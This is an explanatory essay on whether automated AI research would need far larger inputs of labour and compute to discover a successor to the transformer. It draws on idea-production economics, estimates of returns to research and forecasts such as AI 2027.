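# Would Faster Discovery of AI Architectures Require Much Larger Research Inputs?

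## What goes into discovering a new AI architecture?

An AI architecture is the design of a neural network, meaning which operations the network performs and how information flows between them. A neural network is a long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers, and training nudges those numbers until the outputs fit a large set of examples. The architecture determines the form of the calculation before training begins. Since 2017, most leading language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have used an architecture called the transformer.

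Some forecasters nevertheless expect architectures to improve suddenly, over months, once AI systems carry out much of the research. One defence of this expectation is that research inputs would then be far larger than they have ever been. These inputs are researcher labour, computing power for experiments, and the ideas to which both are applied. The strength of the defence depends on how much of these inputs a discovery requires, and at which stages of the process.

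### Recurrent networks and the transformer

Before the transformer, most language systems used recurrent networks, usually LSTMs (long short-term memory networks). A recurrent network reads text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each token, it updates a set of numbers called the hidden state and passes them to the next step. Anything the network retains from the start of a document has to last through thousands of these updates. The steps also have to run in order, because the calculation for token 500 uses the hidden state from token 499.

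The transformer has no such running state. Instead, an operation called attention lets the calculation at each token draw directly on results from all the earlier tokens. In training, the whole text is available from the start, so AI chips can process every token of a passage at once, which is the kind of work they do best. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a 2025 post from the research group Aether, says that parallel training becomes impossible once the calculation at one token involves a nonlinear transformation of the hidden state at the token before. The switch from LSTMs to transformers made a huge difference, and according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, the difference grows with model size.

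Architecture is only one of the things researchers change. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) lists it beside training algorithms, data and scaffolding (the code around a model that lets it use tools or work in several steps), and distinguishes all four from computing power. GPT-3 was basically a larger GPT-2, so that advance came from scale. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, names two landmarks after the transformer, neither of which required a new network design. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings steer a model that has already learned from text. The other is chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

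It is not always clear what counts as a new architecture. A "mixture of experts" model uses only part of its network to process each token. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers) but uses only 37 billion for each token. This is a valuable change of architecture, and Dubach's March 2026 essay *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* counts it in over 60% of the frontier models released in 2025, but those models are still transformers. Mixture of experts qualifies as an architectural discovery if that means finding a network design that does more with the same training compute, or does something earlier designs could not. The dispute over sudden progress is mostly about something rarer, a design that replaces the transformer.

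### Measuring an improvement

A compute multiplier expresses an innovation as the amount of extra training compute it is worth. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives an example in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Suppose a $10 million training run produces a model that solves 40% of some set of coding tasks, and a $100 million run produces one that solves 60%. An innovation with a 2x multiplier would cut the cost of the 40% model to $5 million and the 60% model to $50 million.

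Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, A, which is how much capability each unit of training compute yields. If A rises from 1 to 2, a $10 million run achieves what previously took a $20 million run. If a further 1.2x multiplier does not interfere with the first, A becomes 2.4, and the same run matches a $24 million run at the original efficiency. Amodei reports that every frontier company regularly finds such multipliers, often small ones of about 1.2x, sometimes about 2x, and once in a while about 10x. Companies tend to put the savings into stronger models.

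In January 2025 Amodei guessed that these gains together came to about 4x a year. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a statistical analysis of frontier models, estimates that the training compute needed for the same capability falls about sixfold each year. Both figures are rates of algorithmic progress, Barnett's (2025) term for the development of more efficient algorithms of every sort, not the rate at which new architectures appear. A steady 6x a year could come entirely from data, training methods and adjustments to the existing design, without any successor to the transformer.

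Multipliers are a poor measure of some advances. Forethought distinguishes efficiency improvements, where a new system does roughly what an old one did with less compute, from capability improvements, where it does something new or performs tasks better. Capability improvements are much harder to quantify, though Forethought considers them more important.

### Where the inputs are spent

One idea, letting a language model reason in vectors (long lists of numbers) instead of words, has moved beyond the proposal stage but has not yet been adopted.

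The deepest open-source transformer of 2025 that *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* identifies has 94 layers, which allows about 470 sequential operations per token. Reasoning that needs more sequential steps has to pass through tokens that the model outputs and then reads back in, as in a chain of thought. Tokens carry little information compared with the model's internal state. According to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits, about the size of one number inside the network, while the vector that passes between layers holds several thousand such numbers. Feeding that vector straight back to the early layers, an approach nicknamed neuralese, could transmit over 1,000 times more information.

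Proposing an architecture takes almost nothing but thought. Somebody has to notice the bottleneck and devise a calculation that avoids it. Proposals for this idea are not scarce. According to the Aether post, a double-digit number of papers on recurrent language models appeared in the year before the post.

The next step is a small test. In 2024, Hao and colleagues at Meta converted an ordinary transformer to vector reasoning by training it further, which kept the parallel first stage intact. Geiping and colleagues (2025) built recurrence into their model and reduced the computing needed for training by calculating corrections through only the last few loops. Such tests take a lot of researcher labour, in writing code, finding bugs and choosing settings, but comparatively little computing. The Aether post notes that both designs had unimpressive benchmark scores, and nobody scaled either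 one up to a large model.

If the scores had been better, researchers would have run larger tests, because small-scale results can mislead. If the transformer's lead over the LSTM grew with size, for example, comparing two small networks would have understated it. So researchers train a series of increasingly large models and extrapolate from the results. They usually track the loss, a measure of how badly the network predicts text. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) recommends loss as a research tool because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the long first stage of learning from text.

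*>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), by the AI company Magic, reports such a series for the company's own pretraining recipe, with runs of about 10²¹, 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ operations. (GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵.) On a private collection of code, the 10²³ run matched DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model trained with much more compute, which Magic expresses as a 48x multiplier. On unseen mathematics problems, the multiplier over the same model was 127x, so even a careful measurement yields a range. Both multipliers cover the whole recipe, with no separate figure for architecture.

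Each run in the series uses ten times as many operations as the one before, so the last accounts for 90% of the total. The run that matched DeepSeek cost about $0.5 million, and the next cost about $4 million. A laboratory can afford many small tests but few large ones, so someone has to choose which ideas to test at large scale. Researchers call skill at making this choice "research taste."

Adoption means using the design in the final training run of a frontier model. Experimental compute is the computing power used to test ideas, so it excludes that run and the computing power used to serve customers. Spending on final training and on experiments can differ greatly. DeepSeek put the cost of training its V3 model at $6 million, while Amodei cites reports that the company owned 50,000 advanced chips worth around $1 billion. The cost of one run is not directly comparable to the purchase price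 of chips, but Amodei attributes the gap mainly to chips used for research and development. Outsiders rarely know how a company divides its compute, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as one of three things for companies to disclose.

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, reported no known use of vector reasoning, or neuralese, in a leading company's frontier model, and guessed that the gain was too small to justify the loss of training efficiency. In training, an ordinary transformer can learn to predict every word of "This is an example" at once, because it already has the preceding words. With neuralese, the vector that follows "This" does not exist until the network has finished processing "This", so the network must work through the text one step at a time, as a recurrent network does.

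### A sudden advance in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* is a forecast told as a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain. By January 2027, OpenBrain's model Agent-2 is almost as good as the top human experts at designing and implementing experiments, but its research taste only matches the 25th percentile of the company's scientists. With its help, OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress three times as fast as it would without AI. In March, thousands of Agent-2 copies are working as researchers, and they help to develop "neuralese recurrence and memory", which lets a model reason in vectors and keep a long-term memory of vectors instead of notes. OpenBrain builds both into its next model, Agent-3.

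Extra research is only part of the reason the authors give. They also expect the trade-off to look much better by April 2027 because techniques will improve and a larger share of training will be post-training, the stages after the model has learned from text. Losing parallelism does less harm in those stages. The Aether post describes the same shift: laboratories until recently spent about 100 times more on pretraining than on post-training, and xAI's announcement of Grok 4 seemed to imply roughly equal amounts. The fictional breakthrough therefore depends partly on a change in how companies train models, which would make an old idea more attractive even if research inputs stayed constant.

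The authors also acknowledge that it may not happen, and that the first AIs to automate AI research could still think in mostly faithful English. A more sceptical forecast, *My AI Predictions for 2027*, predicts that language models will still use text-based chains of thought in 2027.

### The argument from larger inputs

Sceptics of the March breakthrough can ask why a successor to the transformer, or even a drastic change to its design, would arrive in a particular few months of 2027. The transformer dates from 2017 and, according to Dubach, was still winning on the leaderboards in March 2026.

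1. The rate at which researchers discover architectures depends on research inputs.
2. At the level of inputs so far, no design has displaced the transformer.
3. A sudden architectural advance would therefore need much larger inputs.
4. Automated research would supply them.

If all four steps hold, we can learn little from the transformer's long run about a world with automated researchers, because it happened with far fewer of them.

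*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models algorithmic progress as depending on investment in compute, so a slowdown in compute also slows the discovery of better methods. Discovery also takes research labour, which copies of AI models could supply. Because training a model takes far more computing power than running it, Forethought estimates that the computing power used to train a frontier model could afterwards run probably hundreds of thousands of copies, and many millions within a few years. Larger inputs can lead to a better architecture only if one exists. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has bet that one does, and that it will be as big a gain as transformers were over LSTMs (quoted in Dubach).

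Steps 3 and 4 are different claims, and either could easily be true without the other. The first is that discovery *requires* larger inputs, which would be false if a handful of people with a modest number of chips could find the transformer's successor next month. The second is that laboratories would *have* these inputs, which would be false if, for instance, automated researchers multiplied but the chips for their experiments did not.

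If a breakthrough needs few research inputs, sudden progress is possible with or without automation, so the forecast could still be right even though this defence of it is wrong. If a breakthrough needs inputs that never materialise, the forecast itself is in doubt. Even if both claims are true, the new architecture might not appear, because the inputs could be necessary but not sufficient.

Astral Codex Ten comes close to making the full argument but doesn't rely on the two claims equally. Alexander starts with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that gives something that has lasted nine years an even chance of lasting nine more. By the same rule, there is a 25% chance that an advance as big as the transformer will arrive within three years, even without unusually large research inputs. Alexander concedes that later discoveries may be harder to find, but answers that fields usually add enough researchers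 to keep the interval between advances about constant. The number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, and AIs will add to it, so Alexander expects these larger inputs to bring the next advance sooner than the rule implies.

"Much larger" also needs a point of comparison. After the March breakthrough, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which *AI 2027* equates to 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times human speed. Taken at face value, that is the labour of 1.5 million exceptional programmers, but OpenBrain's algorithmic progress speeds up by a factor of four. *AI 2027* attributes the difference to bottlenecks and to diminishing returns on coding labour. Even in this scenario, then, an enormous increase in one input produces a fairly modest increase in the rate of discovery.

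## How is research effort turned into a rate of discovery?

OpenBrain's 1.5 million programmer-equivalents produce a fourfold speed-up. Economists who study growth have also found real industries where research effort grew much faster than the rate of discovery. For nearly fifty years, chipmakers doubled the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) estimates that the research effort behind this steady pace had grown 18-fold since 1971. It measures effort as the total research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, divided by the wages of skilled workers.

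### The law of idea production

The economist Charles Jones proposed the usual equation for this in 1995. Jones was describing productivity in a whole economy, but according to Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, economists have since applied the equation to computing hardware, agriculture and medicine. Applied to AI, it is:

g_A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, as before, and g_A is its growth rate. R is research effort, a single quantity that combines labour and experimental compute. θ is a constant that makes the units consistent.

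The duplication parameter, λ, determines how much faster discovery becomes when research effort increases, after accounting for overlap between parallel projects. Doubling effort doubles the pace if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only √2, or about 1.4, if λ is 0.5.

The depletion parameter, β, determines how quickly improvements become harder to find as A rises. If β is 0.5, the same research effort produces half the growth rate once A has quadrupled. If β is 0, ideas never get harder to find, and a fixed number of researchers could sustain exponential growth forever, as many growth models assumed. Bloom and colleagues tested this assumption on chips, crops, medicine and company accounts, and it failed almost everywhere. In the US economy as a whole, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth had, if anything, declined.

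The estimates of β range from 0.2 for chips to 3.4 for the US economy and as much as 7.2 for corn yields. The chip figure is the annual fall in research productivity, or growth per unit of effort, of about 7%, divided by the 35% annual growth in chip density. Chips therefore show the mildest depletion among the positive estimates, even though research effort rose 18-fold. Effort rose that much because chips improved so many times over.

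The growth rate g_A stays constant only if two effects cancel. Growing effort pushes it up at a rate of λ × g_R, where g_R is the growth rate of research effort. Depletion drags it down at a rate of β × g_A. Steady progress therefore requires:

λ × g_R = β × g_A

Rearranging gives g_A / g_R = λ / β. This ratio, called the returns to research, r, is the number of times A doubles for each doubling of R. If λ is 1, as Bloom and colleagues assume, r is about 5 for chips and about 0.3 for the US economy.

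Algorithmic progress has been fast and fairly steady during the transformer era. The balance condition implies that, if β is above zero, progress stayed steady because research effort kept growing. Bloom and colleagues call this the "Red Queen" prediction, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

### What it takes to double the pace

If λ = β = 0.5, then r = 1, and A can keep tripling every year only if R also triples every year.

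Now suppose a company wants to double the growth rate. Growth rates in this equation are logarithmic, so tripling every year is a rate of ln 3 ≈ 1.1 a year. Twice that is ln 9 ≈ 2.2, which is ninefold growth a year, not sixfold. A has not yet changed at the moment the rate doubles, so the whole increase has to come from R^λ, which here is the square root of R. For the square root to double, R must quadruple at once.

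That is enough only for the first instant. Afterwards A grows twice as fast, so depletion speeds up equally, and R has to grow ninefold a year instead of threefold to compensate.

The table follows five possible paths from a starting point where A and R both equal 1.

| Research effort | R after 1, 2 and 3 years | A after 1, 2 and 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 1, 1, 1 | 2.4, 4.4, 7.0 |
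| Triples every year | 3, 9, 27 | 3, 9, 27 |
| Jumps fourfold, then triples every year | 12, 36, 108 | 6.1, 25, 88 |
| No jump, but grows ninefold every year | 9, 81, 729 | 4, 25, 196 |
| Jumps fourfold, then grows ninefold every year | 36, 324, 2,916 | 9, 81, 729 |

A jump alone speeds up growth only temporarily. A grows about sixfold in the first year, fourfold in the second and 3.5-fold in the third, on its way back to the old threefold pace. A ends up permanently four times as high as it would have been, but at the old pace that is a lead of only about 15 months.

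With faster growth but no jump, the first year brings a fourfold improvement, hardly better than before, but the second brings a little over sixfold and the third nearly eightfold. Both paths happen to reach 25 at the end of the second year, and after that the path with the jump falls further behind.

A lasting acceleration therefore requires more than a sudden increase in researchers. If automated researchers arrive all at once and their number then grows no faster than the human workforce used to, the law predicts a year or two of faster progress, followed by a return to the normal rate. Benjamin Jones (2025), a different economist from the Jones of 1995, reaches the same conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*. Where progress is exponential and β is positive, a surge in AI capability has a larger effect at first than in the long run.

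The required jump in effort depends only on λ. Multiplying the pace by s takes s^(1/λ) times the effort, so a tenfold speed-up takes 10 times the effort if λ is 1, 100 times if λ is 0.5, and 10,000 times if λ is 0.25. All three cases are compatible with r = 1, because β could equal λ in each. Most researchers try to measure r, but it is of little use for working out how large the inputs to a *sudden* advance would have to be.

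λ may also be lower when research effort grows quickly. Bloom and colleagues use λ = 1 for their main results, partly because economists have not agreed on a value. But they point out that doubling research within a single year could cause duplication and force laboratories to hire weaker researchers, while a gradual expansion would cause less of both. In a fast-progress scenario, research effort would grow about as quickly as it ever has. Copies of an AI model would not become less talented as their number grew, though they could still duplicate one another's work.

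### Measuring r for AI research

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates r for AI from the balance condition. If progress has been steady, r is g_A divided by g_R, so the estimate doesn't require λ or β.

The difficulty is g_R, because researchers and chips have no common unit. Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each input by its share of research spending:

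g_R = S_L × g_L + S_E × g_E + S_K × g_K

L is human labour, E is experimental compute, and K is inference compute, which here means the computing power used to run AI models while they do research. Each S is a share of the research budget, and the three shares add up to 1.

Spending shares can be used to weight the inputs because a company trying to get the most research for its money will shift its budget until an extra dollar would add the same amount of research wherever it was spent. If an input then takes up 40% of the budget, 1% more of it adds 0.4% to research effort. Suppose labour takes up 40% of the budget and experimental compute 60%. If labour doubles in a year and compute quadruples, research effort grows by a factor of 2^0.4 × 4^0.6, or about three. If the company spends its money badly, the shares reflect only its managers' beliefs about the value of each input.

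For g_A, Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that algorithmic progress in pretraining triples A every year. They also use a yearly tripling for labour, based on data on staff numbers at frontier companies, and for experimental compute, based on an estimate that the computing capacity of the world's AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. They leave out inference compute for lack of data. This gives r ≈ ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. Because labour and experimental compute grow at the same rate in this calculation, the result doesn't depend on the spending shares, which outsiders don't know.

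It would be easy to read too much into that 1. Cunningham and colleagues call the wider calibration "very rough" and are open about the problems with the data:

- The staff figures count all employees, not just researchers, and the estimates range from twofold to threefold growth a year.
- Experimental compute's share of computing is not its share of total research spending, and nobody outside the companies knows what kinds of experiments it goes to.
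- For inference compute, there was no usable series at all. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year.
- Estimates of the training compute of models released since 2024 are uncertain, and g_A depends on them.

Another way to measure g_R is to subtract the growth of input prices from the growth of total research spending. But compute is rapidly getting cheaper while wages are not, and no ready-made price index covers that mix of inputs.

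The choice of g_A also greatly affects r. For pretraining, Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. For the whole of model development, including the stages after pretraining, they list 3.5-fold and 10-fold. If effort triples every year, these estimates imply values of r of roughly 0.4, 0.8, 1.1 and 2.1. The ratio also has a mismatch, because the tripling of A covers only pretraining, while the staff and chips on the other side work on everything.

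If research effort did triple every year and progress was steady, permanently doubling the growth rate of A requires doubling the growth rate of R, from threefold to ninefold a year, whatever the value of r. A higher r would mean that past effort achieved more and that the doubled pace is also higher. The value of r matters much more for whether progress could sustain itself once AI supplies the research effort.

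### Why the data do not settle it

The ratio g_A / g_R equals r only when growth is steady. In the table, the path that grows ninefold a year without a jump has a true r of 1. But in its first year A grows fourfold and R ninefold, so an estimate from that year alone would be ln 4 / ln 9 ≈ 0.6. If research effort has surged in the last year or two, the estimate would be too low for the same reason. Cunningham and colleagues consider the historical pace of algorithmic progress steady enough to use the ratio, but they don't expect it to stay steady if AI starts to accelerate research.

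Researchers do not observe algorithmic efficiency directly, but infer it from the improvement in models that growth in training compute does not explain. This works well only if a better algorithm multiplies the value of compute equally at every scale. But Cunningham and colleagues regard it as settled, based on evidence from Gundlach and colleagues (2025), that past algorithms have helped large training runs more than small ones. The transformer's lead over the LSTM, for example, grows with model size. Such a design would appear to improve as companies trained larger models with it, even if nobody discovered anything for a year. Some of the growth in A that we credit to research effort may therefore come from growth in training compute.

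Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more hopeful explanation. Researchers may have developed algorithms suited to larger and larger runs because they expected compute to keep growing. If compute had been fixed, they might have searched for methods that make better use of small runs, so the bias would partly reflect what they were looking for.

On the input side, Erdil and colleagues describe the more basic problem of deciding whose effort counts. For computer chess, R could be the handful of people working on the best programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrow measure often grows far faster than the broad one because it starts from a smaller base, and that faster growth makes r look lower. Erdil and colleagues report that the data often can't show which measure is right, because no measure of effort fits the record significantly better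 than λ = 0, the assumption that effort makes no difference. Nobody believes that assumption, but inputs and outputs have both been rising, and a short series of rising numbers is consistent with many explanations.

### Estimates from papers and from national statistics

Comparing teams working in the same year avoids part of this problem, because they all start from roughly the same stock of published ideas. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) made this comparison for 151 computer vision networks published between 2012 and 2021 and tested on two standard tasks, image classification and object detection. For each network, they recorded how much it improved on the baseline models of its day and how much computing it used. They estimated the team's skill with a separate neural network, trained on 49,251 machine-learning publications to predict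 citations and journal quality from the authors' records.

Combining both tasks, Besiroglu and colleagues found that 1% more computing was associated with 0.15% to 0.18% faster progress, and 1% more human capital (their measure of the team's total skill) with 0.28% to 0.30%. They concluded that a company spending optimally on this kind of research would put 29% to 44% of the money into computing, depending on which of their models is used. In most American science and engineering, equipment accounts for less than 20% of research spending.

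Their figures also give a rough estimate of λ, which a ratio of growth rates cannot. If a team increases computing and human capital by 1% each, progress speeds up by the sum of the two effects, 0.42% to 0.47%. That puts λ just under 0.5, close to the value in the worked example, so doubling the pace of progress would take a four- to fivefold increase in effort.

Besiroglu and colleagues compared teams, so their estimate misses duplication between teams working on the same idea, and λ for the whole field could be lower. Better teams may also attract more compute, which would make it hard to separate the effect of team quality from that of compute. Because the study measured accuracy instead of efficiency, a team could score well by training an existing design with more compute. The study also allowed each year its own starting level of technology, which accounts for depletion but provides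 no estimate of β, and therefore none of r.

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, used national statistics covering about five decades. They measured research inputs by the total computing power of private computers in the United States and the number of people employed as computer scientists and systems analysts. They measured output by counting AI papers and patents, and by building an index of the best results on 8,858 combinations of machine-learning task and dataset.

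Douglas and Verstyuk took the weights of the two inputs from the share of payroll in the American research industry, rather than fitting them to this record. This gave labour a weight of 0.8 and computing a weight of 0.2. Papers and patents doubled about every ten years while computing doubled about every two, as expected with a weight of 0.2, because five doublings of computing raised to the power of 0.2 make one doubling of output. The fit is decent for such a simple model, but benchmark results doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, much faster than papers. Douglas and Verstyuk suspect that part of the gap comes from their assumption that AI received a constant share of all computing. Sales by Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, rose from 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022.

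This model is less informative than the vision study about a sudden advance in architecture. Douglas and Verstyuk chose weights that add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles output by assumption, and λ must equal 1. The model also has no depletion term. A count of papers gives the paper that introduced the transformer the same weight as any other.

Forecasters who need both parameters usually have to assume one of them. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, combines λ = 0.4 with r = 1.25, a value taken from estimates by Erdil and colleagues for software such as computer vision and chess. Dividing λ by r gives β = 0.32, which is uncertain by about a factor of ten. With λ at 0.4, doubling the pace of discovery takes 5.7 times the research effort.

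### Progress that arrives in steps

In the law of idea production, A rises smoothly, with every extra hour of research adding a little to it. This reasonably describes a company that finds a 1.2x multiplier every few weeks, but it fits architectures less well because they are discovered one at a time.

The chess program Stockfish has improved both gradually and in jumps. Its developers updated it frequently between 2013 and 2024, and Erdil and colleagues plot how much less computing it needed over time for the same strength of play. Most of the curve climbs gently with slight noise, but it jumps conspicuously in 2020, when the developers introduced methods based on neural networks. Erdil and colleagues need a random process with a steady drift, small fluctuations, and occasional jumps to describe the whole curve.

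Averaging hides such jumps. If a new architecture made training ten times as efficient once in nine years, it would contribute a factor of only about 1.3 to the average annual growth of A. An economist fitting the law to a record of threefold annual growth could hardly tell whether that discovery had happened.

One way to adapt the law is to let research effort determine how often large discoveries occur, instead of how fast A rises. Suppose advances as big as the transformer arrive at random, on average once every nine years. This average is only illustrative, since it rests on a single example. The chance of such an advance in any given three months is then just under 3%. With λ = 0.5, quadrupling research effort doubles the frequency and raises the chance to a little over 5%. Raising the chance to 50% would require 25 times the original frequency, which takes 25 times the effort if λ =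 1 and about 620 times if λ = 0.5.

On these numbers, a forecaster who expects a new architecture in a particular season is assuming either a huge increase in effort or an idea that is already nearly ready. But if discovery is a random process, a breakthrough can come next month with no increase in effort, which the smooth law doesn't allow.

The illustration also borrows λ from research that consists mostly of small improvements, and extra effort could affect large discoveries quite differently. Cunningham and colleagues give one reason why. They expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, and they name architecture as an area where checking takes many. If AI improves only some parts of the training process, the remaining parts limit the total gain. For example, if two necessary steps each use half of the compute, reducing one step's compute to zero only doubles overall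 efficiency, however much research goes into that step. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", a temporary acceleration that ends when the neglected step accounts for most of the compute.

Depletion may not be smooth either. In some of the cancer research that Bloom and colleagues studied, research productivity rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it began to fall. They infer that ideas in some fields get easier to find at first. A new architecture could likewise open up a supply of easy improvements in AI, and β would then drop for a while just after the breakthrough. In that case, a constant β fitted to the years spent refining the transformer would overstate how hard discovery would be in the period after the transformer was replaced.

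## Would researcher labour be much larger?

A company that wants ten times as many human researchers has to find them, hire them and teach them how its systems work. Once an AI model can do the job, the company can run as many copies as its chips allow, and every gain in efficiency lets the same chips run more. Chipmakers took decades to expand their research effort 18-fold. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the growth of effective compute at about tenfold a year, and at that rate a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers after little more than a year. On a fixed budget it would take somewhat longer, because part of the tenfold growth comes from spending more on hardware.

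Labour is therefore the input that automation could multiply most. New chips for experiments have to be manufactured, but a laboratory can quickly start running AI researchers on chips it already owns. Chan et al. (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, expect "a larger, smarter, and faster automated R&D workforce". Greater size, quality and speed would each help a research project by a different amount.

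### Thirty copies thinking thirty times faster

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) sets its benchmark for full automation at AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. A company with 1,000 researchers would then have 30,000 artificial ones, doing as much thinking as 900,000 people.

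To convert this into a pace of discovery, Forethought uses a version of the law of idea production. Leaving out depletion, the pace just after the jump is proportional to:

(N^λ × s)^α × E^(1 − α)

N is the number of researchers, s is their thinking speed, and E is experimental compute, which Forethought holds constant. The exponent α, set at 0.5, is the weight of labour relative to experiments. Here λ is 0.6 and applies only to the number of researchers, because thinking faster doesn't make researchers duplicate each other's work.

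Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace of discovery by 30^(0.6 × 0.5), or about 2.8. Having them think 30 times faster multiplies it by 30^0.5, or about 5.5. Together, these changes make discovery about 15 times faster. This is much less than the 900-fold increase in thinking, partly because the researchers' work overlaps and partly because the compute for experiments does not increase.

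The result depends on how the 900 is made up:

| Copies per human researcher | Thinking speed | Pace of discovery |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1x | 7.7x |
| 30 | 30x | 15x |
| 1 | 900x | 30x |

One very fast researcher can use what they learn from each idea to choose the next. Nine hundred researchers who start at the same time can't learn from each other's results first, and some of them will pick the same idea. But faster thinking doesn't speed up experiments. A ten-hour training run still takes ten hours, which would feel like nearly two weeks to someone thinking 30 times faster. The formula accounts for this only crudely, through the fixed weight of 0.5.

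Forethought checks its figure of 15 against people's guesses. In one survey, five researchers estimated that this much automated labour would speed up overall AI progress by 2 to 20 times, which Forethought converts to about 10 times for software alone. When the survey asked about each source of speed-up separately, the answers implied a speed-up of 28 times. Forethought settles on a range of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. It deliberately keeps this estimate low because weaker AI systems may find the easier improvements before full automation arrives.

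In the earlier illustration, an advance as big as the transformer arrives once every nine years on average. If such advances speed up as much as ordinary progress does, the chance of one in any three months rises from just under 3% to about 20% at eight times the old pace, and to about 34% at 15 times. A breakthrough in any given three months would then be a realistic possibility, but still less likely than not.

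### Better researchers

The benchmark specifies *equally capable* systems, so the 900 doesn't account for quality, which could matter more than the number of systems or their speed. Forethought cites two estimates from the research behind *AI 2027*. A "superhuman coder", which matches the best people at programming but has weaker research taste, would speed up software progress fivefold. A "superhuman AI researcher", which matches the best human at the whole job, would speed it up 417-fold. Both numbers are the forecasters' judgements, and the gap between them mostly reflects how much they think research taste matters.

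Researchers who choose experiments better also need fewer of them, and so less compute, whereas more or faster researchers want to run more experiments. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human experts, therefore expresses research taste as a compute multiplier.

In the long run, making researchers more capable may still not substitute for having more of them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats efficiency gains as population growth for artificial researchers, because they let the same chips run more copies. If models became more capable but still needed as much compute to run, the population would stay fixed, and exponential progress could not continue.

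Copies of one model also tend to share its blind spots. Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch AI, suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects that developers will eventually make teams of AI researchers more varied than human teams, but thinks today's AI teams are much less varied.

### A ceiling on useful researchers

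In Forethought's formula, a company can reach any pace by adding enough copies. The formula allows even a thousandfold speed-up, though that would take an absurd ten billion copies per researcher. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, rejects this feature of the standard models. For example, no number of today's engineers, using today's tools, could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to identify improvements, build them and test them, probably over several rounds.

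Trammell therefore adds another quantity, "parallelization technology", meaning the tools and methods for dividing up research, coordinating it and putting the results together. Effective research effort is whichever is scarcer, the raw inputs or the capacity to use them at once. In the notation of the law of idea production, this amounts to:

g_A = θ × min(R, P)^λ × A^(−β)

P is the largest amount of research effort that current methods can usefully absorb. The law applies as before while R is below P, but above P, additional researchers contribute nothing until P rises. For example, if R rises 900-fold, P is 100 times today's effort, and λ is 0.5, the pace rises tenfold instead of thirtyfold, and doubling R from there would not increase it further.

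Having enough chips wouldn't remove the ceiling, because a company can't try every possible model at once. Even if each parameter of a 10-trillion-parameter model could take only two values, storing every possible version would require a structure so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it. Researchers therefore have to choose what to try, and their choices depend on earlier results.

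Trammell gives two more practical reasons. First, experiments have serial depth, meaning that some of their calculations have to wait for others. More chips allow more experiments to run at the same time, but shortening any one experiment requires something else, such as faster chips. Architecture research has serial delays both within and between experiments, since each training run takes time and the large runs have to wait for the small ones. Second, a million researchers are useful only if they can coordinate by making plans that don't overlap, learning from one another's results and combining what they find.

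New copies of an AI researcher can start with everything their predecessors knew, and they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell thinks switching from human to artificial researchers could produce a large one-time jump in P. As an example of the technology improving, Trammell cites Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project. But the workforce could still reach the ceiling if it keeps growing fast enough.

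The long-run outcome depends on how quickly P grows once AI does all the research. If P keeps up with research inputs, progress accelerates as the standard models predict. If P grows more slowly than the inputs but faster than the technology, progress still accelerates, but less quickly. If P grows just fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate won't keep rising.

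Trammell believes that P has usually grown fast enough that a shortage of researchers was the more important constraint. If so, we can estimate λ and β from historical data but learn hardly anything about the ceiling, because research rarely reached it. A value of λ estimated from human teams of ordinary size may be a poor guide to a 900-fold increase. The ceiling also matters more when the increase is sudden, because there is less time to raise it.

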